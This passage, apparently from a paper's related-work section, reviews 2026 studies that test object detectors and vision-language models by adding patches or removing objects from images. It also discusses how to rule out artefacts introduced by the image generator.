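No 2026 study seems to add objects with a generative model and count how often a current detector or vision-language model changes its answer about the objects already there. Several studies come close. Zlotnikov and colleagues changed the surroundings of objects but added no new ones. Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, placed small patches of colour on or beside labelled objects to test three YOLO detectors that find screws in laptops. Patches found by their search caused failures in 10.4% to 26.3% of cases, compared with 1.5% to 9.9% for random patches. The patches could cover the screws, which is not allowed under the insertion relation.

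Wen and colleagues tested 19 vision-language models by removing objects from 307 photographs. They made 1,306 edited versions with Nano Banana 2, a Google image model, and asked the models and 227 people to describe each scene in one sentence. In 57% to 65% of scenes, the object whose removal most changed a model's description was also the one whose removal most changed people's. Two groups of people agreed in 73% of scenes. These results don't show whether the models still recognised the remaining objects, because a description can properly change when an object disappears.

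To check the generator's effect, they remade all 1,306 images with an older inpainting model of a different kind, and the gap between models and people remained. A tester of the insertion relation could similarly paint a car into the same place with two unrelated models. If the detector stops detecting the cyclist both times, an accidental change by one model is less likely to be the cause.
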